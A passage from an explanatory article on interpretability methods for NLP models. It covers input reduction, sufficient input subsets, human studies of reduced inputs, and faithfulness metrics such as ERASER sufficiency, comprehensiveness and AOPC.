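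| A only | 0.9 | Yes |
| B only | 0.9 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.3 | No |

Each word has a leave-one-out importance of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Input reduction deletes one of them, say B, and then has to keep A. A user who sees only A can't tell that B would have worked equally well.

The search for sufficient input subsets also finds {A} first. It then masks A and repeats the process. B's importance is now 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, up from 0, although neither B nor the model has changed. The second sweep returns {B}. With both words masked, confidence is 0.3 and the search ends.

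Carter and colleagues show that this holds more generally. Suppose a model's output is the maximum of several functions of separate groups of words, and each group can reach the threshold alone, but only with all its words. The search then returns every group. If the output is the minimum, all the groups are needed to reach the threshold, so the search returns one set containing all of them. LIME gave the same scores, ½ and ½, for two toy models that differed in this way.

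### When no words are needed

Suppose instead that the model's confidence is 0.8 when both words are missing. The fully masked input already passes the threshold of 0.7, so every selection of words is sufficient, including the empty one. A and B still raise confidence slightly, but neither explains why it is above 0.7.

The method of Carter and colleagues returns no subset in this situation. They describe such a prediction as a sort of default decision that the model would probably make for a vast number of inputs, and say it is hard to see what about this particular input could be responsible. Returning no subset seems better than returning a word chosen by elimination. A version of input reduction that always keeps at least one word would return a word here too, and readers could mistake it for an explanation.

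This is a serious possibility for "did" in the Tesla example, because the fixed context includes the whole passage, and Longpre and colleagues could reduce many SQuAD questions to nothing. Anyone interpreting a one-word question should also run the model on the passage without a question. If the answer is the same, the remaining word doesn't explain why the model chose that answer, though it might still explain part of the model's confidence. In the modified example, raising the threshold to 0.85 would make {A} and {B} sufficient input subsets again, but they would then explain why confidence is above 0.85.

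### Several correct explanations

Knowing exactly how a model works may not settle which words to highlight. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a made-up sentiment model that applies four rules in order. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

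For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model returns 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, the words that triggered the rule. Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all combinations of the other words, are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" ranks above "very" because the model would return 0.7 for "nice" alone and 0 for "very" alone.

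Both explanations describe the model accurately. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), calls the Shapley kind a neighborhood explanation because it covers what the model would do with many variants of the input. It calls the minimal subset a pointwise explanation because it concerns the input as it stands. A test that treats one kind as correct will penalize methods designed to produce the other.

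The pointwise kind can leave out words that the model used. Camburu and colleagues consider a model that adds up the sentiment about each aspect of a beer, with a maximum score of 1. A reviewer writes that the beer has an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), so the total is 1. The subset {"amazing", "appearance"} gives the same total. It omits the smell and taste, which the model also used but whose scores cancelled out. The subset is sufficient and minimal, but it would give a user the wrong idea of how the model worked.

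Masking can also make a set of words sufficient even though the model did not rely on that set for its original prediction. In another of their examples, a model rates taste by assigning each sentiment word to the nearest aspect word, such as "Tastes" or "smell". The review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." In the full review, the model assigns the first "amazing" to the taste and the second to the smell. If only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are left, the model assigns that "amazing" to the taste because "smell" is missing. These two words are therefore sufficient, although the original taste score came from the first "amazing".

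Repeated searching can also miss sufficient subsets. For "Tastes good, refreshing", either {"Tastes", "good"} or {"Tastes", "refreshing"} is enough for a positive taste score. The method of Carter and colleagues would find only one, because it masks "Tastes" before searching again. They chose non-overlapping subsets to keep the search fast and the list short enough to interpret.

### What does it mean for a word to be missing?

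All these results depend on what replaces the missing words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three standards. A set is baseline sufficient if the prediction stays the same when a fixed placeholder replaces everything else. It is probabilistically sufficient if the prediction usually stays the same when random values replace everything else. It is robustly sufficient if no replacement within an allowed range can change the prediction. Input reduction instead deletes the other words.

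Robust sufficiency gives the strongest guarantee. If the allowed range includes every possible value, it also solves the problem with greedy deletion, because adding original words to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes a greedy algorithm that uses this fact to find a subset-minimal explanation with one check per feature. However, each check has to cover every possible replacement, which can be hard when the model is a neural network.

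The guarantee may also be too strong to be useful. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, used software verification tools to find the smallest robust explanations for small sentiment classifiers. They let each left-out word's embedding move only within a chosen region, so the guarantee holds only for that region. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", allowing movement of just 0.1 made the smallest explanation the entire review. They got more useful explanations by limiting the replacements to a region around each word's nearest neighbors.

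Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the model to select its own sufficient subset. Their network has an extra output that scores every part of the input, and the parts that score above a cutoff form the explanation. During training, the network processes each example twice, once in full and once with everything outside the explanation masked. The training objective rewards correct predictions, agreement between the two runs and short explanations. They applied this to BERT, a 2018 language model, on film reviews and on SNLI. For comparison, they ran the search for sufficient input subsets on BERT models trained in the ordinary way.

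| Task | Method | Input kept | Sufficient with mask tokens | Sufficient with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Search | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews | Trained with mask tokens | 29.0% | 98.1% | – |
| Film reviews | Trained with random words | 49.7% | – | 95.7% |
| SNLI | Search | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SNLI | Trained with mask tokens | 39.0% | 95.9% | – |
| SNLI | Trained with random words | 53.7% | – | 95.4% |

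On both tasks, explanations had to be longer to preserve the prediction when the other words were replaced with random words than when they were replaced with mask tokens. A random word can introduce evidence for a different label, while a mask token carries less information. In one negative film review, "don't" and "off" were among the few words needed with mask tokens, but with random words the explanation included longer phrases such as "wandering off the tv".

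The search scores only 49.3% on SNLI, which is surprising because it is supposed to return only subsets that pass its own test. This suggests that the search and the evaluation used different masks or different criteria for an unchanged prediction, so the score is not enough to conclude that searching fails on this task.

Training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on either task, and the explanations took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 15 to 23 seconds for the search. This approach produces a different model that has learned to handle masked inputs, which is an advantage for someone building a new classifier. But it can't explain an existing model, so it doesn't help someone auditing one.

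### Shortening prompts for large language models

Researchers have since used delta debugging to study prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour applied it to a 1,749-character few-shot prompt containing a worked example of turning programming requests into lists of constraints and logical expressions. They wanted to know how much of the prompt a model needed to keep producing the same expressions for two new pairs of requests.

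The algorithm removes large pieces before small ones. It cuts the prompt in half and tests each half alone. If one half passes, it discards the other and starts again with the half it kept. If neither passes, it tries removing each piece while keeping the rest. If it can't remove any piece, it cuts the prompt into twice as many pieces and repeats the process. It stops when the pieces are as small as possible and removing any one of them would make the prompt fail the test, which means the result is 1-minimal. Because language models can give different outputs on different runs, a shortened prompt had to pass the test twice.

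The paper tested six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters in this way, at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 (temperature controls how random a model's word choice is). The procedure removed 65.3% of the prompt on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points across the runs. Temperature had no consistent effect. The procedure removed 72.6% of the text explaining how one request related to the previous one, but only 42.6% of the labels for the requests and 45.5% of the constraints. The paper concludes that models keep the "logical skeleton" of an example. That description is generous, because the procedure also removed more than 40% of the labels and constraints, and the amounts varied widely between runs.

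Passing the test twice didn't always make a prompt reliable. In ten further runs at temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced their original constraints every time when given their own shortened prompts. At temperature 0.5, only three did.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour also gave each model the prompts shortened for the other five. This helps test whether a reduced input contains information about the task or merely triggers the right behavior in one model. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, and those 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairings did, averaging 75.1%. Very short prompts tended to transfer poorly. At temperature 0, a prompt of about 90 tokens shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked in all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while one of about 63 tokens shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked in none.

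Carter and colleagues had seen something similar in much smaller models. Words that were sufficient for one beer-review network were typically insufficient for another with a different architecture. One network responded to general praise such as "delicious", while the other more often needed combinations such as "complex aroma". A smallest sufficient set therefore depends on the model as well as the text, as an explanation of the model should. For the same reason, a short prompt isn't necessarily a good summary of the task. The prompt results come from one worked example and two test cases, so the 65.3% shouldn't be taken as typical of prompts in general.

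Other researchers shorten prompts by rewriting them. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to condense 60 machine-written prompts averaging 128 words. The researchers tried a direct request, an evolutionary search that repeatedly rewrote the best candidates, and reinforcement learning. They scored each new prompt on its length and on how similar its output was to the original output, with equal weight on each. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings.

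With Llama 3.1 8B, the evolutionary search shortened prompts to 4% of their original length, or about five words for a prompt of average length, with an average BERTScore of 0.89. Five words seem unlikely to preserve all the details of a legal or personal problem, and Juston and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure may miss nuances.

Rewriting a prompt, even if it saves computation, doesn't show which of the original words the model used. A rewrite can replace a whole sentence with one new word, and there may be no way to match that word to a particular part of the original. Deletion is more limited, but it leaves only words the user wrote.

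## What did the first test on three tasks find?

When Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction in 2018, they measured whether the words left after deletion meant anything to people. They ran the procedure on one neural network for each of three tasks, then gave the reduced inputs to crowd workers.

### Three models and a few remaining words

All three networks are small by today's standards, and none was built from a large pretrained language model. For SQuAD, Feng and colleagues used DrQA's Document Reader, which runs an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, over the passage in both directions. Its input includes scores for how closely each passage word matches the question. The SNLI model was BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching), which compares the premise and the hypothesis in several ways and combines the comparisons with another LSTM. The VQA model, by Kazemi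 and Elqursh, encodes the question with an LSTM and the picture with an image-recognition network. It then gives some regions of the picture more weight than others, depending on the question.

The 2018 results come from the first version of the VQA dataset, which is the version the code for the VQA model, *Strong baseline for visual question answering*, is for. Answers are harder to guess from the question alone in the second version, because it pairs every question with two images that have different answers.

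On validation data, which the models had not trained on, input reduction left an average of 2.27 words of a SQuAD question, 1.50 words of an SNLI hypothesis and 2.30 words of a VQA question. Unreduced SQuAD questions average about 11.5 words and SNLI hypotheses about 8.3, so roughly a fifth of the words remained in each. VQA questions lost a smaller share of their words because most start with only four to ten.

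These averages come from a beam search for the shortest possible inputs, guided by the gradient estimate. The estimate doesn't seem to be responsible for how short they are. Longpre and colleagues later reduced SQuAD questions for DrQA using exact leave-one-out scores and a narrower beam, and got an average of 2.04 words. (They also allowed empty questions, which lowers the average.)

Confidence changed little after reduction, falling slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rising on VQA. Feng and colleagues show this by comparing the overall distribution of confidence before and after reduction. Confidence in individual examples can change a lot even when the two distributions are similar, as with the rise of 0.13 for "did" and the fall of 0.27 for "dancing".

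The test found that inputs can be cut very short without changing the models' predictions, and that the models' confidence stays high. Accuracy stays the same by design, because input reduction preserves every prediction, right or wrong. Whether these results show a flaw depends on how much anyone could infer from the remaining words.

### What people could do with the same words

For each task, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers tried to answer using the original inputs, and another using the reduced ones.

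Another experiment compared input reduction with random deletion. For each example, the researchers deleted random words from the original until it was as short as the reduced version. Workers saw the original with both short versions and chose the short one they preferred. If they could see no difference, they would choose the reduced version about 50% of the time.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Change | Chose reduced over random |
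|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | −48.86 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | −48.74 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | −2.74 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | −15.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | −35.51 | 61.60% |

Accuracy fell by nearly 49 points on SQuAD and on entailment, but by less than 3 points on neutral. The small drop doesn't show that the neutral hypotheses kept their meaning, because workers were already doing badly on the full versions and people agree least on this class. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement among SNLI annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. A worker who can't tell what a fragment claims could also reasonably choose "neutral", which would count as correct for a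 neutral example.

Human accuracy fell much less on contradictions than on entailments, and some published examples suggest why. In one contradiction, the premise describes a man with his mouth open adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping". A person can still see that this conflicts with the premise. In one entailment, the premise is "trucks racing" and the hypothesis "there are vehicles" shrinks to "are", which gives a person nothing to check.

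The preference results are mostly close to 50%, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs look almost random to people. VQA is an exception, at 61.60%. If each percentage came from 200 independent choices, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so the VQA result is more than three standard errors above 50%. Many of the reduced VQA questions are still readable. A person looking at the picture could answer "letter is on lanyard", reduced from "What letter is on the lanyard", or "are clouds", reduced from "are there any clouds in the sky".

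For entailment, workers leaned towards the random version, but this could be noise. If the 200 SNLI examples were split evenly among the three classes, each class would have about 67, and the standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

### Why the tasks don't share a scale

Because 30% means something different in each row, the table doesn't show that reduction hurts SQuAD and entailment most and neutral least.

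Each SNLI premise is paired with one hypothesis of each class, so the premise alone doesn't indicate the label, and random guessing is right a third of the time. Accuracy on reduced entailments was lower, at 27.66%.

This doesn't make the reduced hypotheses worthless, because workers may choose "entailment" less often when they are unsure. A better check is the average accuracy across the three labels, which would be 33% if workers' answers had nothing to do with the true label, whatever mix of labels they favored. The average was about 47% with the reduced hypotheses and 69% with the full ones. Workers therefore kept more than a third of their advantage over guessing, even with hypotheses of one or two words.

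SQuAD uses F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the person's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the person gave). If the correct answer is "Colorado Springs experiments" and someone writes "Colorado Springs", precision is 1, recall is ⅔ and F1 is 0.8, or 80 out of 100. A phrase picked at random from the passage scores about 4 out of 100.

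People do much better than that with almost no question, because they can guess from the passage what someone would be likely to ask. When Longpre and colleagues randomly shortened 100 SQuAD questions to the length of reduced ones, people scored 26.5 on them. People scored 31.72 on Feng and colleagues' reduced questions, so most of that score may come from the passage. (Longpre and colleagues list the 31.72 as an exact-match score, but Feng and colleagues report it as F1.) The 2018 experiment lacked this control on all three tasks, because it measured only which version people preferred, not how accurately they answered from randomly shortened inputs.

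VQA has no obvious chance level. About 38% of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which is easy to guess if the reduced question still looks like a yes-or-no question. But "Are the cars lights on" shrank to "cars", and someone who sees "cars" next to a photograph might answer with a color or a number. They would then be wrong because they didn't know the type of question, even if the lights are plainly visible.

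The workers here also scored lower on full inputs than people in two other studies. They chose the correct label for full hypotheses 69% of the time on average, while Bowman and colleagues' annotators, a group of about 30 trusted workers, chose the consensus label 89% of the time. On full SQuAD questions, people scored 80.58 here and 91.2 in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. Some errors on the reduced inputs are therefore probably ordinary crowd-work errors, unrelated to the missing words.

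### The argument for overconfidence

Feng and colleagues explain their results mainly by overconfidence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't answer the reduced inputs.
2. The models answer them with high confidence.
3. If people can't answer an input, it doesn't contain enough information to justify a confident prediction.
4. So the models are overconfident on meaningless inputs.

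The link between people's failures and missing information comes from work on images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) discusses "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would not place in any available category. One network in that paper had an error rate of 98.35% on random-noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. Feng and colleagues argue that input reduction gradually turns a valid question into a rubbish example.

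People answered reduced inputs much less accurately than full ones, which shows that reduction removes something valuable. But the claim that they "can't answer" reduced inputs is too strong for VQA, where they were right about 40% of the time, and for SNLI, where they did better than guessing. These averages probably mix hopeless fragments with readable ones like "letter is on lanyard". The experiment also measured people's accuracy but not their confidence. A person who has to choose a label, as a classifier does, may have very little confidence in it. Asking workers to rate their confidence would have allowed a closer comparison with the models.

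The claim about the models is better supported, although the search makes confident results more likely by deleting the words whose removal lowers confidence least. Feng and colleagues did not report how confident the models were on randomly shortened inputs, which would show whether the models are confident about almost any fragment or only about those the search finds.

The word "overconfident" is also a problem. It usually means that a model's confidence is higher than its accuracy, as when it is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9. By this measure the models are no worse on reduced inputs than on full ones, because their accuracy is identical and their confidence is similar. But this is an artifact of keeping only inputs that preserve the prediction. A fair test would consider all the questions about the same passage that could shrink to a fragment such as "did". A confidence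 of 0.91 in "Colorado Springs experiments" would be justified only if about 91% of those questions had that answer. That seems very unlikely, so Feng and colleagues are probably right about "did", but their experiment doesn't measure this directly.

The weakest step is inferring that the reduced inputs lack useful information because people can't use them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) challenged this inference in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. They used a trained network to select the 5% of pixels that mattered most in each image, and blacked out the rest. The remaining pixels look like scattered dots, but the networks were slightly more confident on them than on full images. The researchers then trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these classified similarly masked test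 images with little loss of accuracy. The pixels therefore contained a real statistical pattern, even if people can't use it. Carter and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues never checked whether their reduced inputs contained such a pattern.

This evidence is limited because the original network chose which pixels to keep, so their positions could carry its prediction to the new network. The selected pixels also worked poorly in other networks trained on full images. One network classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained separately, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that input people find meaningless can contain information. Researchers have to test whether this is true of reduced questions and hypotheses separately for each task.

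The term "rubbish" also fits reduced inputs in some tasks better than in others. "Did" isn't a question about anything, so no span in the passage is a good answer to it. But SNLI has a "neutral" label for hypotheses that the premise neither entails nor contradicts, so a model that confidently gives such a fragment that label is arguably right. A confident "contradiction" for "dancing" is much harder to defend when the premise describes people dancing.

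Feng and colleagues also tested whether overfitting late in training makes models overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) connects overconfidence with low-entropy outputs, which put nearly all the probability on one label. If overfitting is the cause, earlier versions of a model should be harder to reduce. They saved DrQA after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each saved version. The early versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have fixed the problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that models need a different training objective. Longpre and colleagues later tested the overconfidence account on pretrained models and found little support for it in reading comprehension.

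### Is the model at fault, or the method?

Feng and colleagues argue that the low score of "Broncos" comes from the model, not the attribution method, and in a narrow sense they are right. But the score also depends on defining importance by the model's confidence, and a different definition can give a different explanation of the same trained network.

Within months, three members of the same team showed this in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018). They kept the trained network unchanged but replaced its usual confidence with a score called conformity. They saved the network's internal representations (the lists of numbers that each layer produces) for every training example. For a new input, they found the 75 closest training examples at each layer. Conformity is the percentage of these neighbors that belong to the predicted class.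 To score a word, they deleted it and measured the fall in conformity.

Wallace and colleagues' SNLI model was about as accurate with this method (81.0%) as with its normal output (81.2%), but the importance scores changed considerably. They looked at 15 words that other researchers had identified as strong clues to one of the labels, such as "nobody" and "cat" for contradiction. They ranked the words in each hypothesis by importance, with 1 as the most important, and averaged the ranks.

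| Giveaway word | Label it suggests | Average rank, confidence | Average rank, conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat | Contradiction | 3.62 | 1.42 |
| no | Contradiction | 5.74 | 2.53 |
| tall | Neutral | 2.61 | 1.09 |
| competition | Neutral | 5.56 | 2.33 |
| animal | Entailment | 4.73 | 2.00 |
| outside | Entailment | 4.80 | 4.08 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than confidence did, and the other, "nobody", was first on both measures. If the network relies on these words, as Wallace and colleagues suppose, then leave-one-out with ordinary confidence missed some of them. But the words predict the label in the data, which doesn't prove that this network used them. The method can also fail to give any word a high score when, for example, a review praises a film in four ways, because removing one of them may not change the neighbors.

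The network's internal representations seem to contain useful information about uncertainty that its final probabilities don't reflect. This is a shortcoming of the model's output, but an attribution method can avoid it by using something other than the output. Wallace and colleagues did not rerun input reduction with conformity, so it is unknown whether the reduced hypotheses would have made more sense. They also say that their approach doesn't extend to reading comprehension, where the model predicts a span.

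Temperature scaling is a simpler repair, but it doesn't work. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities, which can bring average confidence into line with accuracy. It lowers confidence on full questions and fragments alike, and Wallace and colleagues found that it didn't improve leave-one-out explanations. It also can't change which label scores highest, so for any fixed order of deletions, input reduction would stop at the same word.

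Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put more of the blame on the test. A model trained on whole sentences has no data on how to handle a sentence that is missing most of its words, so its output depends partly on things like the random numbers that initialized the network. Their example is a sentiment classifier trained only on single words. To explain its prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's output for the mask. The training data did not determine that output, because the mask never appeared in it.

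Hase and colleagues accept that deleting a word causes the change in the model's confidence. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, and on strange inputs it may reflect accidents instead. On this view, DrQA does make the prediction for "did", but that prediction is a poor guide to how DrQA handles the full question. Feng and colleagues would reply that a good model should be unsure about strange inputs. The two positions are compatible, because the model can be wrong to be confident about "did" even if "did" is also a bad explanation of the original answer.

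### Training the models to be unsure

If the trouble is too much confidence on fragments, an obvious remedy is to train the model to have less. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples, collected every reduced input of the minimum length, and fine-tuned each model (trained it further) to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The sum on the left covers the ordinary training examples x with their correct labels y, and it rewards the model for giving those labels high probability. The sum on the right covers the reduced inputs x̃ and rewards high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

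H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, while three equal probabilities have the maximum, log 3 ≈ 1.10. The objective therefore pushes the model towards giving every label the same probability when the input is a fragment. The weight of this goal, λ, was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches of reduced ones.

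*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) had already rewarded high entropy on ordinary examples to help models generalize. Feng and colleagues rewarded it only on the fragments.

| Task | Mean reduced length, before → after | Model accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 77.41 → 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 → 2.20 | 85.71 → 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 61.61 → 61.54 |

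After fine-tuning, accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer on every task. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" shrank to "Where was Manned Center located" instead of "Where". The improvement was much smaller for VQA, perhaps partly because λ was ten times smaller. Not every example improved. For a premise about a dog jumping over a toy, the hypothesis "a dog playing" had shrunk to "dog", which the premise plainly supports. After fine-tuning it shrank to "playing", which the premise supports less clearly.

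Feng and colleagues then repeated both human experiments.

| Task | Chose reduced over random, before → after | Human accuracy on reduced, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 53.70% → 62.75% | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI, entailment | 42.31% → 50.62% | 27.66% → 32.37% |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.64% → 58.94% | 52.66% → 50.50% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 49.87% → 56.92% | 60.60% → 63.90% |
| VQA | 61.60% → 61.88% | 40.60% → 51.85% |

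The gain on SQuAD is large, but the reduced questions were also more than twice as long, and any five words of a question usually give a person more information than two. The comparison with random deletion is better evidence because the two short versions have the same length. On SQuAD, people went from almost no preference to choosing the reduced question 62.75% of the time. On VQA, the preference didn't change, so the higher accuracy there may come entirely from the extra words. On SNLI, average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 47% to 49%, and for entailment people still had no preference between the reduced and random versions.

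To test whether the choice of fragments mattered, Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on inputs randomly shortened to the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. Training the models to have low confidence on short inputs in general was therefore not enough, and they had to be trained on the particular fragments that had previously left their predictions unchanged.

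Feng and colleagues take this control as evidence that input reduction is good at finding the inputs on which a model is overconfident. It could also mean that fine-tuning blocked the reductions that the search used to make, so the search now has to stop earlier. The longer reduced inputs would then follow almost directly from the training objective, and wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had started to use more of the question when given all of it. Accuracy on full questions barely changed, so it can't show which interpretation is right.

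Hase and colleagues also train on shortened inputs, but with the opposite goal. The entropy objective trains a model to be uncertain when given a fragment, while theirs trains it to make its best guess from the remaining words. They add a copy of each training example that keeps the original label and between 5% and 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. A person given only "sleeping" and the premise about the man adjusting dials would probably guess "contradiction", and would be right to. Given "did" instead, they should probably give up. Neither objective distinguishes between these cases, because each treats all of its shortened inputs alike.

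*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) later applied the entropy idea to pretrained models to reduce high certainty on invalid inputs, and compared it with adding "invalid" as an extra label. The three networks from 2018 had no such option, so DrQA had to select a span even when the question was "did".

Current language models can reply that a question lacks necessary information, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models tend to give a definite answer even when the evidence is insufficient. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Some models noted in their reasoning that information was missing but still answered definitively.

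## How is faithfulness scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model. Researchers usually keep only the words in an explanation, or remove them, then run the model again and record how far its confidence falls. Crowd workers can judge whether a reduced input makes sense to them, but their judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

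The two most common scores come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each label. Let x be the full input, y the model's prediction and r the words in the explanation, and let x∖r be the input without those words. Then

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r)

Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when the model gets only the explanation's words. Lower is better, because a low score means those words support the prediction about as well as the full input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the model gets everything except the explanation's words, and higher is better. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes their tables easy to misread next to ERASER's.

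An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Take the model whose confidence is 0.9 if word A or word B is present and 0.3 if both are missing:

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| A and B | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Input reduction would return only one of the two words. That word would have perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because the model can still make the same prediction from the other word.

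A heatmap gives every word a score, so someone has to decide how many of the top words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. For comparison, they also give the words random importance scores. These are their averaged results for one BERT-based model on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label:

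| Source of the importance scores | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.180 |
| Attention weights | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.487 | 0.081 |

The sufficiency of 0.472 for gradients is barely better than the random row's, and attention weights do worse than random. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these metrics are the best measures of faithfulness, and they say that how best to measure it is an open question.

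### Why reduced inputs get good sufficiency scores

In the Tesla example, confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did", so the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Keeping the whole question would score 0. Lower scores are better, so by this measure "did" is a better explanation than the whole question, even though a person learns nothing from that word.

Reduced inputs score well almost by construction. With three labels, an unchanged prediction must have a confidence of at least one third, so the sufficiency of a reduced hypothesis can't exceed two thirds. The procedure also favors deletions that keep confidence high, which is in effect a search for a low sufficiency score, so a low final score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

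The search doesn't always succeed. In the Broncos example, the final question, "did practice Super?", has a sufficiency of 0.60, up from −0.04 one deletion earlier.

A more informative test compares the reduced input with no words at all. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, build this comparison into their scores. Let D₀ be the fall in confidence when a blank input replaces everything. Leaving aside their rule that negative falls count as zero, their scores simplify to

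normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / D₀

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / D₀

Higher is better for both. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for the full input and 0.8 for a blank one. An explanation with no words has an ordinary sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which looks excellent, but its normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. For a question about a passage, the natural blank input is an empty question with the passage left in place.

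Comprehensiveness is a harder test for "did". It measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer drops when "did" is removed, leaving "What Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which a person would still understand. If confidence barely drops, "did" has a comprehensiveness near zero and was not necessary for the original answer.

### Deletion curves

Choosing a single cutoff for a heatmap is somewhat arbitrary, so many researchers delete all the words one by one and plot the model's confidence after each deletion. They summarize the plot with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For an input of N words and a given order of deletion,

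AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(y | x) − f(y | x without the first i words in the order)]

where i runs from 1 to N. Deleting the highest-scoring words first gives a version of comprehensiveness, and deleting the lowest-scoring words first gives a version of sufficiency.

The published path for the Broncos question is most of such a curve, although input reduction rescored the words after each deletion instead of deleting them in one fixed order. The average fall over its six deletions is only about 0.08, which does not show the sudden drop at the sixth.

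Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that these averages also depend on how the model works, even when the explanation is perfect. They use two toy models with four inputs, all set to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and in a linear model the coefficients are the true importance scores. Deleting the inputs of f₁ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanation of f₂ gets the better score only because f₂ depends mostly on one input.

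Interactions between inputs also affect the AOPC an explanation can get. Edin and colleagues added a model in which either input in a pair is enough, 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄), and one in which both are needed, 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄). They tried every deletion order to find the lowest and highest AOPC any explanation could get.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
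|---|---|---|
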